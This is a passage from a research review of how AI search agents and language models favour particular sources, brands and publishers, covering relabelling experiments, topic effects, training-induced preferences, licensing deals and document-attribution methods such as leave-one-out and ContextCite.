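| Shopping | +19.2 | +40.0 | +64.7 |
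| Accommodation | +2.5 | +11.5 | +24.1 |
| Academic papers | +8.8 | +13.8 | +21.4 |

A difference of 40 points means that models chose the preferred source's address 70% of the time. All 36 differences were positive, and 33 were statistically significant. Since the text and the order were balanced, the address must have caused the differences.

These figures are larger than those in the hiding test partly because the agent had to choose exactly one of two items. In a normal search it can select both, in which case neither source gains. The relabelling test shows that a source's name affects the agent's choice, but the hiding test gives a better estimate of the size of that effect in a search.

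### Brand names and publisher names

A document's publisher is often different from the brand it describes, as when a newspaper reviews an internet provider, and the model may be biased for or against either. Chen and Koudas tested publisher names and brand names separately, using the same models behind ChatGPT and Gemini as in their test of result order.

Chen and Koudas built 60 sets of material, each with a real question, profiles of five products and one excerpt per product from an independent publisher. They tested all four combinations of showing or hiding the brand names and publisher names, and the model had to name its top three products each time. Because the model always picks three, showing the names can't raise every product's chance of being picked. They therefore measured how much each product's chance changed and divided this by the change between two identical prompts. A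 ratio of 1 would mean that the names had no effect.

| Names shown | ChatGPT's model | Gemini's model |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | 2.1 (interval 1.8 to 2.6) | 3.3 (2.5 to 4.5) |
| Publishers | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) |

With ChatGPT's model, the provider Spectrum lost 33 points when its name appeared, while Google Fiber gained 12 and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16.

The design gave publisher names less chance to affect the recommendation, because most of the facts about a product were in its profile, which had no publisher. The model therefore hardly needed to decide whether to trust the excerpt. The results show that brand names can change a recommendation, but they don't show that publisher names rarely affect which page a model cites. Both models are also small.

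Some of the brand effect may reflect real knowledge. Spectrum is mainly a cable company, so a model might reasonably rank it lower on a question about fibre. To rule this out, Chen and Koudas ran another version in which they told the model that the names were random and carried no information. ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three 80% of the time under the most favourable name and 39% under the least favourable. The gap was 18 percentage points for Gemini's model.

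### Is a source's name good evidence?

A model may have good reason to consider the source. A drug dose on a hospital's website is more likely to be correct than the same dose in an anonymous post, even if the wording is identical. Relabelling tests therefore show that a name affects a model's choice, but not that the model is wrong to use it. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. Dai and colleagues advise against removing outlets' names, because models might then cite unreliable sites more often.

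Several results fit this objection. In the study by Song and colleagues, preferred sources tended to offer better items. Across the 20 most common sources for each agent, the preference score correlated with the average share of requirements that a source's items met, at 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for academic papers. The judge saw only excerpts, so sources with more informative excerpts would also score better on this measure. Among the 20 most common shopping sources, the five that most agents avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop.

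Knowing the source can also help when the text leaves something out. Suppose a user wants a shirt for less than $50, and neither of two listings shows a price. If 80% of one shop's shirts cost less than $50 and only 50% of the other's do, the first shop's shirt is more likely to meet the limit. One agent in the study chose a Walmart listing because of "typical Walmart pricing". But if both listings show a price below $50, the shops' usual prices no longer matter. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both listings, the preference weakened in all five models they tested but didn't disappear, so missing prices explain only part of it.

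Some inversions may also be reasonable under this objection. An agent might choose a Booking.com page that doesn't mention a hotel pool over a Facebook post that does, because it doubts the post. Choosing Booking.com over a better offer on Expedia is harder to defend, because the two are the same kind of business. It would be reasonable only if Expedia's listings were less reliable, which the study didn't measure.

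In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts to remove the influence of real reputations. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, each attributed to a different source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This ranking is a plausible rule of thumb, but Schuster and colleagues stress that no ranking is right in every context.

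But the models didn't apply the rule consistently. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government agency's table, even though repeating a claim adds no evidence. When Schuster and colleagues named two users above a single copy of the table, the models favoured the agency, even though two users who agree would provide a little more evidence than one. The models were apparently responding to the repeated text and not to the number of people behind it.

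Legitimate trust also can't explain why ChatGPT's model used brand names even after Chen and Koudas told it they were random. Nor does it explain some of the preferences Khan and colleagues found when they replaced outlets' names with facts about them. Some models favoured outlets with more followers on X, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, though both convey the same information.

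Associated Press Fact Check is equally reliable under its full name and its handle, but GPT-4.1-Nano favoured it only under its full name. A model may be right to give less weight to an unfamiliar handle. But if its preference depends on how familiar a name looks, a dishonest publisher could benefit by imitating a well-known name.

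## Why do source preferences differ from topic to topic?

A search agent may cite a hospital in one answer and a newspaper in the next. The searches for the two questions also retrieved different documents, so the change in citations doesn't show that the agent's preferences changed. Such a difference has four main explanations.

The web may offer different sources on each topic. Hospitals, for example, publish many pages about drug doses and hardly any about mortgages. The agent may also word its queries differently, for example by adding "site:nih.gov" to health queries but not to travel queries. When choosing among the retrieved documents, the model may give more weight to a source in its field of expertise, favoring a medical journal on drugs but not on image recognition. Or it may have learned to associate a name with quality in one field and apply that association in another, where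 the name is a poor guide to quality.

| Explanation | Prediction for the search results | Prediction for a relabelling test |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | The source is common on one topic and rare on the other, however the agent words its queries | The name has the same effect on both topics |
| Query wording | The gap shrinks when the developer removes names and site restrictions from the queries | The name has the same effect on both topics |
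| Credited expertise | There need not be a gap | The name helps more in the source's own field |
| Misplaced association | There need not be a gap | The name also helps in a field where the source has no special standing |

A relabelling test can't fully show whether a model favours a source on a topic because it treats the source as an expert or because of a misplaced association. Distinguishing the two also requires evidence of how accurate the source's documents are on each topic. More than one explanation can apply at once, since a model that treats a source as an expert may include the source's name in its query.

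### The topic interaction

The topic interaction is the preference for a source in topic 1 minus the preference for it in topic 2. With two sources, A and B, it is

interaction = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

where each term is the chance that the agent picks that source's document on that topic in a matched comparison.

Raw citation rates can suggest a large interaction between source and topic when there is none. For example, we can assume that all documents retrieved from two invented newspapers, the Courier and the Herald, are equally good and equally well placed.

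| | Retrieved | Cited, given retrieved | Cited overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, health | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Herald, health | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Courier, finance | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Herald, finance | 60% | 40% | 24% |

The agent cites the Courier 22 points more often than the Herald on health and 14 points less often on finance, a difference between topics of 22 − (−14) = 36 points. All 36 points come from retrieval, because once the agent has retrieved a document, it favours the Courier by 10 points on both topics, an interaction of 10 − 10 = 0. The raw difference is therefore not evidence that the agent trusts one paper on health and the other on finance. Replaying the queries with any newspaper names removed would help show whether the supply of articles or the wording of the queries is responsible.

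The size of the interaction also depends on whether preference is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose the agent cites fewer documents on finance, so that it cites 10% of the Courier documents it retrieves on that topic and 6.9% of the Herald documents. The preference falls from 10 points to 3.1, an interaction of 6.9 points. Yet the odds of citing the Courier are 1.5 times the odds of citing the Herald on both topics, so there is no interaction in the odds. The number of citations does vary by topic. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an audit of four AI search engines, reports that answers about the environment cited 10.9 pages on average and answers about politics 7.7. An interaction in which the preferred source changes is safer evidence, because it appears on both scales.

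### Journals and shops outside their field

The clearest evidence that models credit sources with expertise on particular topics comes from relabelling tests by Khan and colleagues. When models chose papers for a university reading list, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health and 19% on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The supply of sources and the wording of queries can't explain these gaps, because the models did not search.

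Best Buy's drop to 51% on groceries removed its advantage but did not put it behind other shops. The medical journal did fall behind, to 19%. Some of that fall was inevitable, because the average rate is always 50% and the computer-vision venues rose. The test had 50 venues, ten from each of five fields. If the ten computer-vision venues had beaten all the others, and the others had been equal, each of the others would still have won 19.5 of its 49 pairings, or 40%. The journal fell further than that because it also ranked below most venues from other unrelated fields.

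The preference can also reverse between topics. Models favoured the computational linguistics conference ACL over the computer vision conference CVPR for linguistics papers, and the reverse for vision papers.

These results are consistent with the model preferring sources it treats as expert on the topic, but relabelling also creates odd combinations. For example, the model may avoid a computer-vision paper labelled as coming from a medical journal because the pairing looks like a mistake.

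*PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour* were exceptions, ranking highly in every field. This is partly reasonable for *PNAS*, which publishes research from across the sciences. It is harder to justify ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above the machine translation conference WMT for papers on computational linguistics. This ranking may reflect a misplaced association with prestige, though Khan and colleagues note that the models may also have been unfamiliar with some venues.

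Topic mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects. Probably only a few models show large differences between product types, too. Across all the shops, the standard deviation of the selection rates was 18 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 20 for Phi-4, but at most about 6 for the other ten models.

### One score per brand, or one per question

Chen and Koudas looked for differences between questions within a single market, home internet. They recorded which brand each answer named first, and used the Bradley–Terry model to predict the order of pairs of brands on held-out days. The model predicted 64–67% of pairs correctly with one overall score per brand, and 74–79% with a separate score for each brand on each question.

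The second figure is close to the best possible, because answers to the same question agree on which brand of a pair comes first only 78–81% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so for ChatGPT the overall score gains 14 percentage points over guessing and the question-specific scores gain another 10. A brand's general standing explains more of the order than the particular question does, but an audit that gave each brand one score would miss a good deal of the variation between questions.

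These were live answers, so the differences between questions could come from retrieval or from the model's beliefs. Relevance plays a part in which pages are cited. For each page, Chen and Koudas compared the questions for which it was cited with those for which it was not. In 88% of comparisons, the page better matched the question for which it was cited.

Agents' beliefs about a source's expertise probably play a part too. Spectrum did worse on fibre questions once its name appeared, seemingly because agents credited it with little expertise in fibre. Measuring the interaction between source and topic would require the same test on questions where being a cable company is no drawback.

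The importance of prior knowledge also varied between their two markets. The figures below are for ChatGPT.

| | Home internet | Proposal-writing software |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the model named a tracked brand without searching | 61–72% for large providers | 2–16% |
| Queries with a brand the user hadn't mentioned | 28% | 3% |
| Citations to websites the model had named without searching | 47% | 32% |
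| Odds of naming a brand if a cited third-party page named it | 4.2 times as high | 39.7 times as high |

Third-party reviews matter far more when the model doesn't know the brands. The gap between 28% and 3% is the most direct evidence that query wording differs between topics, and the model's prior knowledge seems to be the reason. Different models are unfamiliar with different topics. Gemini's model, for example, could name the small software vendors for 60–96% of questions.

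### Different kinds of request

Song and colleagues compared much broader categories. Among the 20 most common sources for each type of request, they identified those that most agents preferred or most agents avoided. In academic search, most agents preferred 14 of the 17 sources identified, but they avoided 6 of 8 in shopping and 6 of 7 in accommodation.

The ratings average zero within each type of request, so they show how a source compares with others for the same type of request, not whether agents trust academic sources more than shops. In academic search, many of the most common sources scored above the average, which also includes rarer sources. In shopping, several of the most common sources were social networks that sell little themselves. Much of the contrast between the two topics may therefore reflect which sites are common in the search results.

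The three types of request also involve largely different sites, so most sources have a score for only one type and can't be compared across types. Facebook is one exception, and most agents avoided it for both shopping and accommodation.

In the relabelling test, a source's name affected the choices of 11 of 12 agents more for shopping than for accommodation. For Llama-4-Scout, the difference between preferred and dispreferred names was 48.8 points for shopping and 2.5 for accommodation. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano, with 19.2 points for shopping and 24.1 for accommodation. The effect may be larger for shopping because agents guess missing prices from a shop's reputation. But the test compared different names for each topic, so the choice of names could also explain the gap.

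### News and general searches

Audits of commercial engines cover more topics but show less about causes. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations in conversations with models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. About 9% went to news outlets. In 9,098 English answers that cited news, question topic was not significantly associated with the share of left-leaning or low-quality outlets, and it had only a few significant associations with the share of right-leaning or high-quality ones. Yang concludes that the patterns come mainly from the systems rather than from what users ask.

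This is weaker evidence against topic differences than it may seem. Yang measured the mix of outlets within news citations, so the analysis would miss a topic on which the engine cited government websites instead of newspapers. The engine could also favor different outlets on different topics without affecting the result, as long as those outlets had the same political leaning. The analysis also controlled for a numerical summary of each question's meaning, which overlaps with its topic, so this control may have absorbed some of the topic's effect.

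*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries in 26 categories. It found that 37% of all the domains appeared only in the AI engines' answers. The engines had the same web to draw on, so availability alone doesn't determine which sources they cite.

More than half of the queries that returned malicious domains were about arts and entertainment, people and society, finance or sports. But arts and entertainment, people and society, and sports made up 63% of all queries, so the four topics would account for most such queries even if every topic were equally risky.

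### AI-written sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment, and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. AI-written pages made up a larger share of the pages cited on health than on the environment. The environment had the most AI-written pages in total (1,633, compared with 1,408 on health) because answers about it cited more pages. Dividing their counts by the number of distinct pages each engine cited gives the following shares.

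| Engine | Health | Environment | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 32% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| All four | 16% | 13% | 11% |

Three engines had their highest share of AI-written pages on health, but ChatGPT had its highest on the environment. If the web's supply of such pages were the only cause, the topics should come in the same order for every engine. Unless errors in detection account for the difference, the engines' queries, retrieval or choices must also matter.

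The health and politics questions came from Search Arena, while the environment questions came from a climate chatbot used mostly in France, so some of the difference between topics may come from how people phrased their questions. The shares are probably too low overall, because the totals include about a quarter of pages that the tool could not check.

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's AI Overviews on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, Google's term for subjects that can affect a person's health, finances or safety. The overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even at the same retrieval rank. The difference came mainly from citations to documents that were not among the retrieved results, so controlling for a visible ranking may not control for everything the engine retrieved.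 The study had no comparison group of everyday queries, so it doesn't show whether sensitive topics differ from others.

### The same subject in other languages

The language of a question can change an agent's sources even when the topic stays the same. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions in seven languages, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. It cited none in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, so a shortage of web pages is unlikely to fully explain ChatGPT's drop in citations, especially in Japanese.

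The measured preference for local sources also depends on how researchers identify them. Only 3.3% of citations for Twi and Nepali went to national domains, compared with 38.0% for Japanese and Spanish. But many pages in a local language are on international or foreign websites, such as the Spanish section of the US government's MedlinePlus. When the audit also counted these pages, the share of suitable citations for Twi rose from 2.5% to 37.6%. Comparing web domains alone would have made a difference in where pages are hosted look like a lack of pages in the user's language.

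### What answers alone cannot show

Sometimes the obvious explanation is that the available sources differ from topic to topic. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT models with web search checked claims that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had already reviewed. Between 44% and 59% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Few other websites would have had a page that answered the question so exactly, though an audit could report these links as a preference for PolitiFact on politics.

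Source preferences also differ between medical topics. *AI dialogues in cartilage repair* found that 19 of the 20 sources behind ChatGPT's answers on cartilage tissue engineering were academic or governmental. This is probably because universities and government laboratories do most of the work in the field. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* found that 61.4% of the links in Copilot's answers about dietary supplements went to unregulated medical websites such as blogs. Supplements attract more commercial and amateur writing than tissue engineering does, which may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different engines and source categories.

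AI systems' answers can leave out sources that are available on the web. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) collected articles that AI systems had cited on five questions about the US midterm elections. For three of the questions, too few of the cited articles were right-leaning to make a balanced set, but a targeted search found suitable ones. The systems may not have searched for these articles, may not have retrieved them, or may have retrieved them and cited others.

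*Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of the references that chatbots give for questions about surgery, has the same problem. The chatbots cited more health portals for a question about weight-loss surgery than for questions about cancer. The study suggests that the training data may be biased and that the web may have more commercial content about weight-loss surgery, but either cause could produce the same list of references. For a chatbot that searches, the candidate sets would help to tell the two apart. If portals made up the same share of the candidates on both subjects, the difference would have to arise when the model chose among them. If portals were more common among the candidates for weight-loss surgery, rerunning the search with neutral queries would show whether the chatbot's query wording was the reason.

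## Where do source preferences come from, and what reduces them?

A model can learn to favour a source even if its training rewards only choosing the better item. Suppose a model practises choosing between two products, and Amazon sells the better one in 80 of 100 examples. In 60 examples the model can tell from the text which product is better. If it guesses at random in the other 40, it gets about 60 + 20 = 80 right. If it instead picks Amazon whenever it is unsure, and Amazon has the better product in 80% of those cases too, it gets 60 + 32 = 92 right. Training therefore strengthens the habit of picking Amazon. The habit will matter most when two products are equally good, because the model then can't choose between them on quality.

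### An experiment with invented shops

Song and colleagues tested whether this happens by using invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, so that the models had no earlier beliefs about them. They trained three open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. It compares both probabilities with those under the original model to limit how far the trained model drifts.

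Each of the 5,000 training pairs contained two real products found for the same shopping request, and the better product met exactly one more requirement than the other. Song and colleagues varied only how often the better product carried the target shop's name. After training, the models chose between products that met the same requirements.

| Better item carried the target's name in training | Target chosen between equally good items |
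|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% |
| 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% |

As in the relabelling test, every product appeared under both names and in both positions, so a rate of 75% means that the name determined, on balance, about half of the choices.

This is strong evidence that training can produce source preferences this way, but not that existing preferences arose this way. In live searches, the sources that agents prefer tend to offer better items, and a model trained on data with the same pattern could have learned to favor those sources as a shortcut. But Song and colleagues don't know what the commercial models' training data contained.

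The same method can weaken a model's existing preference. Before the extra training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 53.7–62.7% of equal pairs. After training in which Amazon had the better item half the time, they chose it in 49.7–51.9%. When Amazon had the better item in only 20% of training pairs, its share fell to 17.7–25.3%, so overcorrecting produces the opposite bias.

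### Filling gaps from a shop's reputation

The agent that chose a listing for its "typical Walmart pricing" apparently used the shop's reputation to supply information missing from the text. Song and colleagues tried three ways to weaken this tendency in five models: adding the same suitable price to both listings, telling the model that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price", and telling it that the less preferred shop is usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop.

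| Model | Nothing changed | Price added | Told the address is uninformative | Told the other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price removed most of Tulu's preference, which fell to 59.3%, but hardly any of Qwen's. Qwen may have been making assumptions about other missing details, such as quality or delivery. Each product also seems to have stayed with its own shop in this test, so differences between the listings may explain part of the remaining preference.

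The claim that the other shop is cheap lowered the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points, but four of the five models still chose the preferred shop more than 70% of the time. The claim may not have corrected the preference, because it works like an advertisement and might also sway a model that had no preference. Repeating the test with two shops that the model treats alike would show how much of the drop is a new bias.

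### Telling a model to ignore the source

Khan and colleagues got a similarly poor result from a more general instruction. They gave models left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event and told them not to favour any news source. This barely changed the models' choices, and in some cases they chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often. This result also fits Chen and Koudas's finding that ChatGPT's model kept using brand names after they told it the names were random.

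Models follow instructions much better when given something to look for. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4%, and the faster seller 69.3% of the time when told to prioritise delivery, up from 53.9%. Comparing two prices is easy, but ignoring a name may require the model to know how much the name has already affected its judgement. The two kinds of instruction aren't quite comparable here, though, because few of these sellers are well known, so the model probably had no strong preference to overcome.

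### Pretraining and later training

Models first learn from huge collections of web text (pretraining) and are then trained further to be useful assistants (post-training). Source preferences may come from pretraining, since models from different companies rank sources in much the same order and were probably trained on many of the same pages. The evidence for this is still indirect.

The one direct check of whether these preferences come from pretraining text was negative. Khan and colleagues searched ten pretraining collections for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards", the quality they had asked the models to judge. The models ranked CNN and the BBC high and Fox News low, even though Fox News appeared near the phrase more often. This rules out only the very simple explanation that models rank an outlet higher the more often its name appears near the phrase. A sentence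 that accuses an outlet of lacking journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it, and a model can learn an outlet's reputation from text that never uses the phrase.

There is better evidence that post-training shapes source preferences. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which share a base model. Meta trained the first to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the second on the output of its reasoning model, R1. Their shared pretraining can't explain the difference. Khan and colleagues contrast this with earlier research that traced most of language models' human-like reasoning biases to pretraining. Their comparison covers only one pair of small models, and it shows that post-training can change source preferences but not which part of post-training changed them.

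A search model may acquire source preferences from another model whose outputs it was trained on. OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, describes the first search model as a version of GPT-4o trained partly on outputs from o1-preview, another OpenAI model. If o1-preview favoured certain sources, the search model could have learned to favour them too, but this is speculation.

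Users' ratings seem to contribute less to source preferences, at least for news. In the public comparisons of AI search systems that Yang analysed, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets significantly affected which answers people preferred. Training a model on such votes would therefore do little to directly make it favour reputable or left-leaning outlets.

### Instructions and rules that companies add

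A company can also create a preference without any training, by naming sources in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In the experiment with the supposedly cheap shop, one sentence about a named source shifted choices by 7 to 23 points. System prompts are therefore a plausible cause, but there is little evidence that companies use them to favour named publishers. A developer who writes the prompt can find out whether it causes a preference in their own agent by deleting the names and replaying the same searches.

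According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT selects products using data from merchants and other providers, OpenAI's policies, and answers the model generates before it considers any new search results. The model's prior knowledge is therefore one input to product selection, though the page doesn't list the weight of each input. ChatGPT also uses the user's saved memories and custom instructions, so two users may see different products.

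After a user picks a product, ChatGPT separately ranks the shops that sell it. OpenAI lists the factors as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the product's maker or primary seller. An earlier list, reported by Search Engine Land, also included whether the shop had enabled Instant Checkout, OpenAI's system for buying inside ChatGPT. Under that rule, a shop could rank higher by adopting an OpenAI feature, and testing the language model alone would not have revealed this.

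Publishers can also remove themselves from an agent's choices. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page, ChatGPT can include a website's content in summaries only if the site doesn't block OpenAI's search crawler, the program that collects pages for the search index. The BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its content. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Perplexity cited it in 36% of answers and Google's AI Overviews in 52.5%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found the BBC in 28.5% of Grok 4's answers and in at most 0.2% of those from three models by OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests that Grok's developer may be less strict about publishers' restrictions.

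Models rank the BBC highly in relabelling tests, so the model's source preferences are very unlikely to explain the BBC's absence from ChatGPT. Blocked access is the best-supported cause outside the model, because OpenAI's documentation describes the mechanism and the citation counts are consistent with it.

### Do licensing deals buy citations?

OpenAI has licensing deals with many publishers, and ChatGPT cites some of them remarkably often, but OpenAI's public statements don't settle whether the deals cause the citations. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI named partners such as Axel Springer, Reuters and the Financial Times, and explained that ChatGPT search uses content they supply directly. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* mentions only "multiple factors" in ranking and guarantees no one a place. OpenAI's denial that partnerships influence product results applies to shopping,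 not news. In 2024 Nieman Lab reported that OpenAI had offered publishers "priority placement" in conversations, but it also found that ChatGPT couldn't then reliably link even to its partners' most notable stories.

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compared answers from ChatGPT's website with answers from the developer interface (API). The Decoder reports that the study covered more than 24,000 answers, and that the sites of Welt and Bild, two German newspapers owned by Axel Springer, received about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API. Welt was the most cited source on the website and the 61st through the API.

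A deal that applied only to the website would produce this gap, but so would a different search index or system prompt. The website also favoured well-known media in general. Public broadcasters' share was almost three times as high on the website (34.6%) as through the API (12.2%), while the share of the two Axel Springer papers was more than six times as high.

A second comparison is between assistants. *The New Gatekeepers*, by the PR agency Fink & Fuchs, summarises a study by the think tank Agora in which ChatGPT cited Welt more often than its next nine most-cited sources combined. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini all cited a public broadcaster most, so the supply of German news can't fully explain Welt's lead. In Britain, however, ChatGPT cited the Guardian, an OpenAI partner, in 58% of the answers that IPPR collected, and Google's Gemini cited it in 53%, so the deal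 with OpenAI may have made little difference.

The largest dataset comes from OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell marketing tools. Their *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers 129.3 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, cited pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 citations, 48% more than the 6.9 for publishers without any deal. But the partners' lead across all seven AI search products was 46%, which suggests that most of their lead on ChatGPT reflects the size and popularity of the publishers that OpenAI signs.

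Publishers that signed only with OpenAI provide better evidence. Their lead was 112% on ChatGPT and 45% elsewhere, so they did about 1.46 times as well on ChatGPT as their general popularity would predict (2.12 / 1.45). This is some evidence of an effect, but the averages leave out pages that received no citations, and OpenAI's partners may differ from other publishers in ways that matter only to ChatGPT.

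Search data gives less support to the idea that partners get special treatment. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT’s Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* describes the French consultancy Resoneo's analysis of 1,249 ChatGPT answers from July 2026. OpenAI's own search index returned pages from hundreds of outlets that had no deal with OpenAI, and these pages matched partners' pages in format, length and freshness. Resoneo didn't test whether partners' pages ranked higher or received more citations.

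The evidence that deals increase citations is suggestive but weak. A better test would track publishers before and after they sign, along with similar publishers that never sign, and record both search results and citations. If deals increase citations through the search index, a relabelling test on the model would not detect the effect.

### What each remedy costs

The effects below come from different tests and use different measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

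| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the training data | Amazon's share fell from 54–63% to 50–52% | Requires training access and thousands of labelled pairs |
| Supply the missing fact | Preferred shop's share fell by 3–28 points | Extra searches, and the fact may not be available |
| Tell the model to ignore the source | Almost none | Cheap, but may give false confidence |
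| Assert the opposite belief | Preferred shop's share fell by 7–23 points | The developer must know which source loses out, and the claim may be false |
| Tell the model what to prioritise | Choices by price or speed rose by 15–22 points | The model pays less attention to other qualities |
| Hide names and addresses | Gap between preferred and dispreferred sources narrowed by about 12 points | The agent loses evidence about reliability |

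Supplying the missing fact is the best first step for an agent that shops or books hotels. It gives the agent better information without removing any, so it helps even if the agent had no source preference. Shuffling the results is even easier, but it addresses a different problem. *BiasBusters*, a study of how models choose between software tools, notes that random order can counter a preference for a position, but a preference for a particular tool needs a deeper fix.

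Hiding sources' names from an agent can do harm when documents disagree. Suppose a hospital's pages give the correct drug dose 95% of the time, anonymous posts give it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two give different doses and exactly one is right, the hospital is right in 0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 89% of cases. An agent that can't see the names and finds both texts equally convincing can only guess. Hiding the shops' names would do much less harm if the agent were comparing two listings of the same shirt at the same price, although it might still need to know about returns or fraud.

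Balanced training carries a milder version of the same risk, because it teaches the model that a source's name is unrelated to its quality, which is wrong wherever some sources are better. A developer could limit the balancing to requests where the listings contain all the relevant facts, and leave the model free to consider the publisher on medical or legal questions. Song and colleagues tested balanced training only on shopping, so whether a model can learn to ignore the publisher on some requests and consider it on others is an open question.

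None of these remedies helps a source that the search tool never returns, such as a publisher that blocks the crawler.

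## How can one measure which documents an answer depended on?

Attribution methods measure which documents an answer relied on by deleting documents from the model's context and checking how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. These methods are needed because logs can't show this reliance.

### The quantity to measure

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out the problem in this form. A model has read some documents and given answer R to question Q. The researcher deletes some of the documents and, instead of letting the model write a new answer, has it score the old one:

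f(S) = P(R | S, Q)

Here S is the set of documents left in the context. The model gives each word of the answer a probability based on everything before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. If removing the paediatric society's page lowers the probability of "Creatine is probably safe for teenagers" from 0.8 to 0.1, the answer relied heavily on that page. The same method works for a single sentence of a long answer, which is useful because different sentences often rely on different documents.

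A document can cause a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads a page and gives the wrong dose, no document supports that dose, but deleting the page would make the model less likely to give it.

Because f(S) is the probability of one exact wording, it can fall even if the model would still make the same claim in other words. Computing it requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to a text that the researcher supplies. Without that access, the researcher has to generate new answers and either count how often the claim still appears or have a second model grade them.

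### Deleting one document at a time

The simplest score is leave-one-out, which deletes one document *i* from the full set C and leaves the others:

score of *i* = ln f(C) − ln f(C without *i*)

With *m* documents, this takes *m* + 1 model calls, one for the full set and one for each deletion. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made it more than 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters. It reuses the model's stored computations for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the work. It also deletes whole paragraphs first, then single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. The largest speedups can come from having a small model of the same family score the large model's answer. When the small model discarded half of the text, the remaining half still contained 90% of the passages that mattered most to the large model.

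None of this fixes the main weakness of leave-one-out, which is that it can give no credit to documents that contain the same information. Suppose an agent answering a question about creatine retrieves three documents. A and B report the same safety review, and C is about gym shoes. The model gives its original answer with probability 0.9 if it has A, B or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. Deleting A leaves B, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A's score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 = 0. B and C also score zero. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that someone who trusts such scores and discards both duplicates loses all the value the documents provided.

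### Deleting random combinations

ContextCite deletes many documents at once. It draws a random subset, keeping each document with a probability of one half, and computes f(S). It converts this to log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), and repeats the process for 32 to 256 subsets. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

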